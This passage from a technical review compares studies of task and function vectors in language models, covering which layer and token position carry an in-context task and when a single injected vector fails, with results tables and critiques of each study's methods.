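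The trained vectors beat both kinds of extracted vector at every layer. They match or exceed few-shot accuracy most clearly when injected at early layers, and their accuracy tends to decline with depth. They still achieve substantial accuracy at late layers, where the extracted vectors collapse. The same advantage appears in Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Yang and colleagues conclude that there is no critical depth beyond which a model cannot use an injected vector. The collapse that Todd and colleagues found is therefore specific to the vector they injected, and a different vector can still work at those layers.

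Trained vectors also work at other token positions. A trained vector added at the fourth token of the prompt, again at layer 16, reaches 78.4%, compared with 2.2% for the hidden state and 2.7% for the function vector. This comparison disadvantages the extracted vectors, because the fourth token is near the start of an eight-demonstration prompt, where the model has processed hardly any of the task.

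A vector that works at some layer need not resemble anything the model computes there. Gradient descent optimizes the vector to raise the probability of the right answer, so it could produce one that triggers capitals from a layer where the model has not yet identified the task. The training therefore shows where a vector can give the model a task, but not where the model stores a task when it reads demonstrations.

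### What late vectors do differently

Yang and colleagues also find that vectors trained for early and late layers work differently. On the film review task, they decoded the last token's hidden state after each layer by applying the model's output step early, to see which words the state made likely. The label words "positive" and "negative" became likely only several layers after a vector was injected a quarter of the way up the model, but immediately after one was injected three quarters of the way up. When decoded directly, the early vector gives unrelated tokens and the late one gives task words, although in Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B both kinds give many irrelevant tokens.

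In Llama-3.1-8B, the change occurs between layers 18 and 20 in a test of every second layer. At the same depth in an ordinary few-shot run, the model's states start to point towards the label words. A late vector seems to promote the possible answers directly instead of conveying the task. This works well when there are two labels to choose from, and four of the seven datasets in the average have between two and six. It would help much less with capitals, where each country has a different answer. The late-layer averages may therefore overstate how well a late vector can convey a task in general.

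A transfer test supports the same conclusion. A vector trained on one true-or-false inference task scored 46% on another task with the same label words, but at most 1.3% on each of the remaining five datasets.

Two explanations of the late collapse appear to conflict. Todd and colleagues argue that later layers must process a function vector nonlinearly. If the vector simply favored certain output words, the residual stream would carry it to the output equally well from any layer. They also argue that adding a fixed offset $v$ cannot turn each word of an antonym pair into the other. If $\text{big} + v = \text{small}$ and $\text{small} + v = \text{big}$, then $2v = 0$, so the offset does nothing.

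Yang and colleagues, by contrast, find that the later layers transform the effect of a trained vector almost linearly. For each injection layer, they fitted a matrix $W_L$ that predicts the change in the final hidden state from the injected vector. They used this matrix to construct a substitute vector, which matched the original's accuracy at most layers. The matrix strongly rotates vectors injected at early layers but hardly rotates those injected at late layers.

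Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish a linear change to the vector from no change at all. The late collapse rules out the vector reaching the output unchanged, but it is still consistent with a rotation, which is linear. A vector that layers 10 to 20 must rotate would also fail if it were injected at layer 24, after those layers.

Some of the conflict remains, because a fixed matrix produces the same shift for every query. That is enough for film reviews, where the shift can raise both labels and the content of the review can determine which one ranks higher. For capitals, it would raise the same cities for Egypt as for South Africa. Todd and colleagues found that the capitals vector raises different words for different queries. For South Africa, it raised the log probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3, although "London" is among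 the words the vector decodes to. On this task, the vector's effect in the later layers depends on the query, which the linear account tested on film reviews does not cover.

### Evidence from runs without an injected vector

Researchers can study gathering without injecting anything by masking attention. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) let a model read translation demonstrations normally up to a certain layer and then blocked attention to them. Blocking attention after about layer 14 of 32 did not make the translations worse, because whatever the model needed from the demonstrations had already reached the tokens after them.

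This shows that gathering ends by a relative depth of 0.44 at the latest, but not that the information sits in one token. In a masked run, the query tokens also retain information from the demonstrations, whereas an injected vector has to supply everything through one hidden state. A model could pass the masking test at layer 14 even if a single vector doesn't work well at any layer.

An experiment by Hendel and colleagues tests the single state more directly, although it does use injection. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and overwrote the last arrow's state with the vector for another task. The later layers could still attend to the original demonstrations. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The arrow's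 state at the chosen layer therefore mostly outweighs the demonstrations. The lower figures may reflect some influence from the demonstrations or an imperfect vector.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define a task vector without intervening on the model. For each layer, they take the average hidden state over long sequences from one task and subtract the average over all tasks. Across 12 pretrained models, they find task representations concentrated in a band of middle layers. This is independent support for the usual summary, because the measurement doesn't involve an injection layer. It shows that the states of different tasks are distinct in those layers, but it does not prove that later layers use the difference.

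The same paper has a theoretical result on how many layers a transformer needs to apply a task. Suppose that a hidden state is approximately the sum of a general average, a mixture of task vectors weighted by each task's probability, and a part for the current token. Under some further conditions, two additional transformer layers and a suitable output step can then produce nearly optimal predictions. The theorem is about what a transformer can express, and it assumes that the next token depends only on the task and the current token. Recalling a capital may take many more layers. How many remaining layers are too few therefore depends on how hard the task is to apply.

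Nadaf uses the *logit lens* to find where the answer appears. This method applies the model's output step to the hidden state after each layer, and Nadaf checks whether the correct word is among the ten most likely. On zero-shot prompts without a vector, the answer becomes readable only at layers 28 to 32. The paper contrasts this with steering at layers 2 to 8, a gap of more than 20 layers. The gap is still about 17 layers when measured from 11.4, the average best layer of the base Llama model.

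Such a gap is to be expected if a vector has to enter before the model computes the answer. It is weak evidence of where the task is stored, because the logit lens detects the answer ("Cairo"), while a task vector is supposed to encode the task ("name the capital"). The logit lens can also miss information that is present. In 10 of Nadaf's 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens did not find the answer at any layer. A small neural network trained to read the hidden states recovered the answer in five of those ten.

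Placed on the common scale, the measurements spread over most of the network:

| Measurement | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest task-carrying heads, Todd and colleagues | GPT-NeoX | 10–20 of 44 | 0.23–0.45 |
| Default injection of the function vector, Todd and colleagues | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 70B | 9 of 28, 15 of 44, 26 of 80 | 0.32–0.34 |
| Masking demonstrations becomes harmless, Sia and colleagues | A 32-layer model | About 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
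| Function vector loses its effect, Todd and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 20–25 of 40 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Trained vectors start to push answers directly, Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 18–20 of 32 | 0.56–0.63 |
| Answer becomes readable, Nadaf | 32-layer models | 28–32 of 32 | 0.88–1.00 |

The order fits a sequence in which attention heads gather information about the task, later layers apply it, and the answer appears last. The best layer in a same-layer sweep usually falls between the layer where the heads finish gathering this information and the layer where a function vector stops working. Because the rows come from different models and tasks, they make this sequence plausible but don't show that it occurs in any single model.

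### Replacing, adding and the strength of the vector

How a vector is injected can change the result as much as the layer does. Todd and colleagues added the average hidden state of GPT-J's last token to zero-shot runs and reached only 9.5% accuracy over six tasks, against 57.5% for the function vector and 5.5% with no vector. Hendel and colleagues replaced hidden states in the same model instead of adding to them and did far better on similar tasks, so the 9.5% alone doesn't show that a whole hidden state carries the task poorly.

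| GPT-J task | Without a vector, Hendel and colleagues | Replaced state, Hendel and colleagues | Replaced state as a share of few-shot accuracy | Function vector, Todd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 19% | 72% | 90% | 83% |
| Antonym | 43% | 68% | 87% | 48% |
| English to French | 14% | 34% | 63% | 45% |

The last two columns are the closest to comparable, since Todd and colleagues count only queries that GPT-J answers correctly with ten demonstrations, but the studies still differ in template, data and how they choose the layer. Todd and colleagues accept the first token of a longer answer, and their translation data exclude cognates, words that look alike in both languages. Hendel and colleagues use only single-token answers and translate the most frequent words. GPT-J's accuracy differs between the studies even before a vector is injected. It gets 43% of antonyms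 right in one, but averages 5.5% over six tasks in the other, so its accuracy there can't exceed 33% on any single task.

Results within single studies are more informative. Todd and colleagues also added the average hidden state to prompts with shuffled outputs, such as "France → Lima". This raised accuracy from 39.1% to 79.5%, compared with 90.8% for the function vector. The average state therefore contains the task, but it fails when the receiving prompt has no examples to show the format or kind of answer expected. The layer also matters, since adding the average from layer 12 to zero-shot prompts gave 24.3% accuracy on the antonym task alone.

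Simple arithmetic suggests why adding a whole state is a weak method. Let $c$ be what all states at the last token have in common, $q$ the part specific to the query and $\theta$ the part specific to the task. The zero-shot state is then $c + q$, the averaged few-shot state is $c + \theta$, and the injection methods give:

- Replacing the state: $c + \theta$
- Adding the difference between the few-shot and zero-shot averages, as Nadaf does at strength 1: $c + q + \theta$
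- Adding the whole few-shot average: $2c + q + \theta$

GPT-J rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each layer processes it. This turns $2c + q + \theta$ into roughly $c + \tfrac{1}{2}(q + \theta)$, which halves both the query and task terms. Subtracting the zero-shot average before adding would show how much of the poor 9.5% result comes from doubling $c$.

The labels "replacing" and "adding" can also mislead. Yang and colleagues describe their hidden-state baseline as an addition, but the vector they add is the few-shot state from a prompt that ends in another query, minus the zero-shot state of the query under test. Adding this vector to that zero-shot state cancels the zero-shot state and leaves only the few-shot state. Their 37.8% is thus a result for replacement, and it nearly equals the 37.3% for the function vector on the same model, data and prompts. Their results don't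 show the large gap that Todd and colleagues found between a hidden state and a function vector. However, they inject at layer 16 of 32, while Todd and colleagues inject function vectors a third of the way through the network, so a shallower injection might have favored the function vector.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* uses both approaches on its small models: replacing a state, and adding a difference from an uninformative context. It tests only whether each method detects a task encoding that is better than random. That is sensible for deciding whether a task vector exists, but comparing best layers requires accuracies.

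Methods that intervene at every layer have no best layer to report. One baseline in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, adds combinations of attention and feed-forward outputs at every layer. For the replaced hidden state and the function vector, the paper selects layers or heads using 32 labeled examples, so one more correct answer raises the measured accuracy by about three percentage points.

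Researchers who add a vector at one layer have to choose the layer and the vector's strength together. A weak vector may need to be added early so that many layers can act on it, while a strong one may work later but disrupt the query's information if added early. Nadaf searches over both, so the best layer in that study is the best at the best-performing strength. A sweep at a fixed strength of 1, like that of Todd and colleagues, could peak at a different layer in the same model.

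## Which token should the vector be read from?

The layer sweeps in pretrained models read the hidden state of a single token, the last one before the answer, at different layers. But the model computes a hidden state for every token, and a prompt with eight demonstrations has dozens of tokens. The vector could be read from any of them, so researchers have to choose a token position as well as a layer.

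### Why the last token is the usual choice

The model predicts the answer from the last token's hidden state, so this is the natural place to look for a representation of the task. It is also the easiest place to inject a vector, because the vector passes through the remaining layers directly to the output. A vector injected at an earlier token affects the answer only if attention heads in later layers carry information from it to the last token.

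The last token differs from earlier tokens in the query in what the model has to predict next. All of them can attend to every demonstration, including the "Q" before "Egypt" in the "Q:" and "A:" format. Whatever the task, "Q" is followed by a colon, the line break after "Egypt" is followed by "A", and "A" is followed by another colon. That final colon is the only place in the query where the next token depends on whether the task is to name a capital or a currency. The colon after "Q" is an intermediate case, since the model can expect another country there but doesn't yet have to name its capital or currency.

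### The last token has also seen the query

The last token, an arrow, comes after the query, so its hidden state mixes the task with the query. A dummy query such as "Peru" keeps the real query out of the vector but adds information about "Peru". Blocking attention to the query would keep both out, but it worked poorly when Hendel and colleagues tried it. They don't explain why. One possibility is that the model never processed an arrow during training without attending to the input before it, so its later layers can't use the resulting state.

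In the same paper, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task formed a distinct cluster and were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. They conclude that neither the demonstrations nor the dummy query has much influence on the vector.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the type of query often changes with the task. Every capitals prompt ends in a country and every antonym prompt ends in a word like "happy", so part of the clustering could come from the queries. A vector could also contain a lot of information about Peru and still lie closer to other capitals vectors than to antonym vectors. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes naturally formed task vectors as often weak and mixed with information from the input queries, and cites this as a reason for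 training models to form cleaner ones.

A vector read from "Q" or the colon after it would not be contaminated by the query, which comes later. But it would be useful only if the model had already formed a representation of the task at that token.

### The best token may depend on the template and the model

The last token may be an arrow, a colon, an equals sign or a word such as "is", depending on the template. The model has learned different things about each of these tokens from ordinary text, and their hidden states start with different values at the first layer.

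Training may determine whether a model stores the task at a separator, since the small regression models trained from scratch formed task vectors only in prompts without one. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* studies linear transformers, a simplified kind of model, and finds that task vectors do form at a separator between input and output. However, prompts with and without the separator give identical performance. The vectors help only when training randomly drops tokens, because they then serve as backup copies of demonstrations that may be missing. Transformers therefore don't all naturally store the task at an arrow, and the best readout position in one model or template may be wrong for another.

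### Five tokens tested one at a time

Li and colleagues tested the choice of token directly in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They used 14 simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals, English to French, picking one word from a list, and counting the fruits among three words. The "Q:" and "A:" template contains five formatting tokens that are the same for every task: "Q", the colon after it, the line break before "A", "A", and the final colon.

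For each token, such as "Q" or the line break, they recorded the hidden state in a few-shot prompt and used it to overwrite the state of the same token in a zero-shot prompt, at the same layer. They repeated the layer search for every token, which matters because the best layer for the final colon could be a poor one for the others. They also varied the number of demonstrations.

| Token | Comes after the query? | Model must predict next | Restores the task in Gemma 3? |
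|---|---|---|---|
| "Q" | No | Colon | Almost never |
| Colon after "Q" | No | The input | Almost never |
| Line break before "A" | Yes | "A" | Almost never |
| "A" | Yes | Colon | Almost never |
| Final colon | Yes | The answer | Yes, except in two counting tasks |

For most tasks, accuracy was close to zero when the vector was read from any token except the final colon, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Another colon in the same prompt also failed, so the final colon must work because of its position just before the answer, not because it is a colon.

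Some of the other tokens did partly restore three tasks: naming the company behind a product, picking the color from a list with two animals, and choosing the first of five words. They also partly restored some tasks with longer answers. In Qwen3 models, the "Q" token had some success as well.

Li and colleagues think these partial successes probably occur because the answer sometimes starts with the same token as the input. When the task is to choose the first word of "envelope, pasta, cake, toucan, create", a vector that only makes the model copy the start of the query produces the right answer every time. The explanation fits this task perfectly, and it fits the color task whenever the color comes first. It fits the company task less well, because copying would only help with products named after their maker, and "Windows XP" doesn't begin with "Microsoft". Repeating the test without items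 whose answer and input share a first token would show how much of the success comes from copying.

Li and colleagues also built function vectors for each token, reselecting the attention heads and injection layer for each one. In Qwen3, these also worked mainly at the final colon, so the pattern there doesn't depend on using whole hidden states. In Gemma 3, they couldn't get function vectors to restore a task, possibly because the vectors were too small relative to the hidden states, so the Gemma result comes only from replacing hidden states.

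### Reading from one token and injecting at another

As in a same-layer sweep, a failure in this test could come from the reading or the injection. The state at "Q" may not contain the task, or it may contain the task but have no effect when injected there. Five tokens give 25 combinations of readout and injection position, and the main test covers only the five where the two positions match.

Li and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments with prompts of eight demonstrations. In one, they took states from the other tokens and injected them at the final colon. In the other, they took the final colon's state and injected it at the other tokens. They searched for the best layer for every pair and left out items whose answer was the first word of the query, so copying can't explain these results.

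Moving the state from the colon after "Q" to the final colon partly restored performance on some tasks, although the state had almost no effect at its original position. So some task information is present before the query appears, in a form that later layers can use at the right position. This state contains no information from the query, but it works less reliably than the usual vector, and its success varies considerably between tasks and models.

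Moving the final colon's state to other tokens worked mainly in Qwen3, where several of them could pass the task on. Those tokens fail the original test because their own states lack a usable task vector, not because the model can't use one there. A position that is poor for reading can therefore still be good for injecting, and Yang and colleagues' trained vectors, which also worked at an early token, support this.

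### The task can be decoded from all five tokens

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on hidden states to test what information the states contain. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of the 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated. For each combination of layer and token, they used 100 states per task and kept a quarter for testing. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

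The probes identified the task almost perfectly from all five tokens, including those with near-zero accuracy in the injection test. Both kinds of task information appear only after one complete demonstration. After that, a probe can identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but vectors that work when injected appear mainly before each answer.

The probes could have been detecting vocabulary rather than the task, since a prompt full of countries is easy to tell from one full of adjectives. Li and colleagues tested this with nine list tasks that draw on the same words, such as reversing a list or choosing its last item. Accuracy remained high, so the probes can't have relied on the input words alone.

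The signal that identifies the task is largely the same at tokens that restore the task and tokens that don't. To test whether the final colon stores the task in a completely different way from the other tokens, Li and colleagues trained probes on the other four tokens and applied them to the final colon, using layer 29 of the 27B model. The probes were always right for tasks other than list operations. For list operations, they were right 75% of the time, or 81% when the training data left out the colon after "Q", compared with about 3% by chance.

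### Why the two tests disagree

Probes find the task represented at every formatting token, while injection tests find it only at the final colon. These results are compatible because the tests require different things. A probe has to distinguish between 14 known tasks, which takes less than four bits of information, and it can use any difference in their activations that it learns during training. An injected vector has to make the model answer "Egypt" with "Cairo" using only the computations that the later layers already perform.

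A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A failed injection shows that one state at one layer isn't enough to produce the task, but the model could still use that state together with others. Li and colleagues call the decodable signal "inert" and the injectable one "active". "Active" is well supported, but "inert" goes beyond the evidence because they tested the other tokens only one at a time.

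In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report an even sharper contrast in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. From layer 4 onwards, their probes distinguished eight tasks perfectly, both at the last token of the final demonstration and at the separator after it. They also averaged the hidden state at a single position over ten prompts for one task and patched the average into a prompt with five demonstrations of another task. Patching did not make the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Accuracy also stayed at 100% when they set the last demonstration token's state to zero at layer 14, so the model could do the task without it.

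They conclude that no single position is enough, but they didn't test the last token before the answer. When Hendel and colleagues overwrote that token in their test with conflicting tasks, the model mostly switched tasks. A result of zero is also more likely in this setup than in a zero-shot prompt, because four intact demonstrations and most of the fifth still point to the original task.

Cheng and Zhang also added noise to the first token of the query and found that accuracy fell by 53–100% in layers 0 to 14. They take this as a sign that the query position is necessary for the task. However, the noise also damages the query, so the model could fail to capitalize "cat" even if it had identified the task correctly.

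Evidence for two distinct signals comes from Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of more interpretable directions called features, on the 18-layer Gemma 1 2B. They found two kinds of task feature:

- *Task-execution features* have 90% of their total activation on the arrows. In ordinary text, an antonym feature of this kind becomes active at "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym appears.
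- *Task-detection features* have 97% of their activation on the output tokens and none on the arrows. They become active once a pair is complete, for example after a country and its capital.

When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features, the matching execution features became much weaker for most tasks, but not for the profession and "-ing" tasks. This suggests that the model first encodes what each pair has in common at the output tokens, then converts that into an instruction for the next answer at the arrow. A probe could identify the task from either signal.

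The figure for arrows is partly a result of the method, because the execution features came from decomposing task vectors read from arrows. The behavior in ordinary text is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that choice of token.

### Which tokens the model relies on

A third test hides tokens instead of reading or replacing them. Bai, Huang and colleagues used it in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), before the token-by-token injection tests. They divided the demonstrations into template tokens (such as "Article:" and "Answer:"), stopwords (such as "the" and punctuation) and content words. The model processed all the demonstrations normally, but the test example could attend to only some of these types. The instruction and the demonstrations' labels were always visible to it.

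They call a group of tokens *performance-critical* if accuracy rises clearly when the test example can attend to the group and falls clearly when it can't. Averaged over six text classification datasets with four demonstrations each, the results were:

| Model | Everything visible | Content hidden | Stopwords hidden | Template hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58% | 57% | 48% | 34% |
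| Llama 33B | 82% | 80% | 77% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71% | 67% | 68% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 79% | 57% |

Preventing the test example from attending to the content words has little effect on accuracy, although those words contain nearly all the information in the demonstrations. Deleting them from the prompt lowers accuracy more, to 70% in Llama 33B, compared with 80% when they are present but hidden from the test example. The template tokens and stopwords must therefore already carry some information from the content words when the test example attends to them.

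The wording of the template also matters. When Bai and colleagues replaced the template words with random strings, average accuracy fell from 82% to 68% in Llama 33B and from 75% to 16% in Llama 7B. Using different random strings in each demonstration usually lowered accuracy further, which suggests that repeating the same strings helps the model collect information at them.

These results add to the injection tests because the hidden tokens include line breaks and colons inside the demonstrations. Bai and colleagues found that keeping the line breaks visible recovered much of the lost accuracy. On one inference dataset, hiding the colons while leaving the rest of the template visible lowered Llama 13B's accuracy from 69% to 60%. Li and colleagues found that a line break could almost never restore a task by itself. Such tokens can therefore supply information that the last token needs without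 holding a complete task vector.

But the two studies used different models and tasks, and the one model family they share behaves differently. On three of the datasets, Gemma 3 4B still reached 81% accuracy with the template hidden, compared with 86% with the content hidden. Accuracy fell to 18% only when the stopwords were hidden too, so the stopwords seem able to substitute for much of the template in this model.

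## When does a single token position fail?

For a task like naming capitals, the hidden state of the last token before the answer works almost as well as the demonstrations themselves. Capitals are a favorable case because the answer is a single word and one demonstration is almost enough to identify the task. A vector from one token often works much less well when the rule only becomes clear from several demonstrations or the answer has several separate parts.

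### One vector per prompt or one per demonstration

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two places to read a vector in prompts such as "China is Beijing. Japan is Tokyo. Germany is". The *global task vector*, which is the usual task vector, is the hidden state of the final "is". A *local task vector* is the hidden state of a demonstration's answer token, such as "Beijing" or "Tokyo". A prompt has one global vector and one local vector per demonstration.

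The experiments used two kinds of task. In knowledge tasks, such as capitals, antonyms or a person's religion, the model has probably seen the pairs in training, so the demonstrations only need to show which kind of pair is wanted. In categorization tasks, the demonstrations define the rule. For example, the correct label may be 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for all others. After "cat is 0" and "monkeys is 1", the label could change from 0 to 1 at four, five, six or seven characters. A five-character string labeled 0 would leave only six and seven. Each demonstration can therefore add information, whereas "Japan is Tokyo" adds little after "China is Beijing".

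In an earlier version of the study, *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that one demonstration in an ordinary few-shot prompt raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%. On string length, the model needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80%.

The global vector replaces the state of "is" in a zero-shot prompt. Each local vector replaces the state of the matching answer token in a dummy prompt, which has the same number of demonstrations but different inputs and random labels. Knowledge prompts had four demonstrations and categorization prompts had eight, except for one version with sixteen. The table gives accuracy at the best layer, with each vector taken from a single prompt.

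| Task | LLaMA 7B: few-shot | Global | Local | Llama 3 8B: few-shot | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple string (only a and b) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Complex string (any letters) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| y ≥ x, 8 demonstrations | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
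| y ≥ x, 16 demonstrations | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Antonyms | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Capital | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Language | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Profession | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Religion | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that some tasks, particularly categorization tasks, have no global vector. The LLaMA 7B results fit this conclusion poorly. Local vectors do better on simple strings, 0.66 to 0.49, but their largest advantage is on religion, a knowledge task, at 0.80 to 0.49. On average, they beat global vectors by 13 points on knowledge tasks and only 7 on categorization tasks. Averaging global vectors over many prompts recovers much of the loss on religion, so part of that gap comes from noise in single vectors.

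The results for Llama 3 8B support the distinction much better. Local vectors gain about 10 points on categorization and almost nothing on knowledge tasks, and Qwen 2.5 7B shows the same pattern. Even in these models, local vectors usually do worse than real demonstrations.

### An unequal comparison

Local vectors have two advantages in this test besides the token they come from. There are four to sixteen of them instead of one, and they go into a prompt that already contains demonstrations. The demonstrations' labels are random, but they still show that every answer is 0 or 1, which a zero-shot prompt such as "aab is" does not.

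This affects the scores because Zheng and colleagues count any output other than 0 or 1 as wrong, and they report that failed global vectors often produce such outputs. If a third of the outputs were other words, a score of 0.49 would mean the model was right 73% of the time when it answered 0 or 1. Scoring only the choice between the two labels would show how much of the gap comes from these other outputs.

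Guessing also gives a high baseline. A model that answers 0 or 1 at random gets half the strings right, so the local score of 0.66 is only 16 points above chance. If the coordinates in the "y ≥ x" task were random digits from 0 to 9, always answering 1 would score 0.55, the same as LLaMA 7B's local vectors with sixteen demonstrations.

Random labels can help on knowledge tasks too. A prompt that assigns religions to the wrong people still shows that the answer is a religion, and there are few common ones. GPT-J likewise got over a third of answers right when Todd and colleagues shuffled the outputs in its prompts, without any vector. A fairer test would inject the global vector at the final "is" of the same random-label prompt.

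Erasing hidden states avoids the problem because it needs no dummy prompt. Zheng and colleagues ran the model on ordinary demonstrations and set the hidden states of some answer tokens to zero or random values. Accuracy on the capitals task held up until they had erased the states of every answer token, while accuracy on the string task fell gradually as they erased more.

The model therefore relies on its answer tokens in both tasks. It could gather information from them in the same way in both and still produce declines of different shapes. One remaining country and its capital are enough to identify the task, while each missing string removes evidence about where the label changes.

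### Changing the token moves the best layer

On capitals in LLaMA 7B, local vectors, which are read from answer tokens, work best at layers 6–10 (relative depth 0.19–0.31). Global vectors, which are read from the final "is", work best at layers 12–15 (0.38–0.47). Whether early or middle layers would seem to matter most therefore depends on which token a researcher reads, even with the same model and task.

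The rough model of a same-layer sweep as a trade-off between gathering the task and applying it predicts this shift. The token "Beijing" only needs information from its own pair, so it can be ready early, and it has to be ready before the model passes its information to the final "is". Zheng and colleagues found that at layer 14, the attention with the most influence on the output ran from the final "is" to the answer tokens.

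They interpret the order of the layers as a sign that local vectors converge into a global one, which is plausible for capitals. They found no such progression in the string task, which is unsurprising since the global vector performs near chance there.

To test what the local vectors contain, they also removed the ten dimensions that best encoded the length of each string. This badly damaged accuracy in early layers but made little difference from about layer 13. They conclude that later local vectors encode a more abstract rule than length. Another explanation is that the final token has already collected the lengths by then. The earlier version of the study supports the first explanation, since it reports that local vectors at layer 13 still work when injected.

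Cheng and Zhang found a similar early depth with a different test. In the experiment where patching one token failed to switch a model's task, they also replaced the states of all the demonstrations' output tokens at once. When they inserted states from an uppercase task into a prompt that demonstrated repeating a word, the model switched tasks 94% of the time at layer 8 of 28, a depth of 0.29. Replacing only the inputs, or only the final pair, never worked. Layer 8 was the earliest of the four layers they tried in this model, so the peak could be earlier.

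That pair of tasks was one of the best of the 56 tested. The average success rate across all pairs was only 16.7%, and 40 pairs were below 10%. Replacing many positions can work when replacing one doesn't, but it doesn't reliably transfer a task into a prompt that demonstrates a different task.

### Answers with several parts

A longer answer isn't necessarily a problem. In Llama 3 8B, Zheng and colleagues used a global vector to translate phrases such as "Black cat" into French and got 79% exactly right, compared with 81% for local vectors. With 100 test phrases, the difference could be due to chance. The usual vector works less well when the parts of an answer require different operations.

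Tikhonov and colleagues tested such a case in Llama-3-8B. Each of seven demonstrations turned a description of a car into a JSON record, such as `{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`. The researchers measured the probability of the correct next token at six points in the record, averaged over 100 test cases. In one condition, they injected the usual vector at the arrow before the record. In another, they took the state just before the same field name or value in the last demonstration and injected it just before the token to be predicted. All injections were at layer 15.

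| Token to predict | No vector | Usual vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The usual vector has almost no effect at any of these points. For example, it raises the probability of the right city from 0.54 to 0.55, while the matching vector raises it to 0.93. The model does fairly well on the city without any vector, probably because the record already contains a completed color field that shows the format.

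The field names are weaker evidence than the values. A state read just before "city" in the demonstration may already contain the prediction "city", so it could produce the right word without encoding anything more general. But the values change from car to car. In one example, the state from just before "Berlin" in the demonstration made the model begin writing "Sydney" for the new car, so that state must contain something like an instruction to give the city from the description.

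Tikhonov and colleagues take the usual vector's failure as evidence that it lacks part of the task. However, they injected it further from the tokens they measured than the matching vector. A vector injected at the arrow can affect later tokens only through attention above layer 15, while a matching vector is injected where the model makes its prediction. Separating the two explanations would require injecting the usual vector at those later tokens.

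Li and colleagues did this with *mixed-generation tasks*, which apply a different operation to each word. The correct answer for "upper, Greece, artists" is "lower, Athens, artistes", which gives an antonym, a capital and a French translation. The vector from the final colon restored the first operation but not the later ones. It was sometimes enough for a whole answer when the same operation applied to every word or the task was to rearrange a list.

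They then injected vectors at the commas in the answer, just before the model produced the next part. With the state of the final colon, the next part was right at most 0.4% of the time in all six Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, compared with 20–46% with the state of the matching comma in a few-shot prompt. Distance from the injection point therefore can't explain why the colon vector fails on the later parts. The colon vector doesn't contain those operations in a form the model can use at a comma.

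A comma's vector also has a narrow scope. After it restored the next part of the answer, any remaining parts were right at most 1.6% of the time. It also worked less well than a task vector for a single operation, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model spreads each later operation over the colon and the comma. In a mixed answer, a usable vector appears just before each part, which extends their finding that, among formatting tokens, it appeared mainly just before the answer.

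Counting fails for a different reason. Counting the colors or fruits among three words requires only a one-word answer, but even with 32 demonstrations, the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in all three Gemma 3 models. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has to track intermediate results as it counts, and that it may not store them all in one place or may be unable to resume counting from a single state.

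### A task vector as a single demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes a general reason for such limits: an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from all the demonstrations in the original prompt. The argument starts from linear transformers that learn to predict $y = Wx$ from example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. In the simplest case, one layer estimates the matrix $W$ by adding up a contribution from every pair:

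$$\hat W \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

A task vector mixes the pairs with weights $\beta_i$ before this step. The later layer then sees only one blended input $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and one blended output $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, so for a new query $x$ it predicts

$$\hat W x \propto \bar y\,(\bar x^\top x)$$

The part in parentheses is a single number, so the query can change the size and sign of the prediction, but the prediction always lies along $\bar y$. A matrix with this property has *rank one*. Several separate demonstrations can produce a matrix of higher rank.

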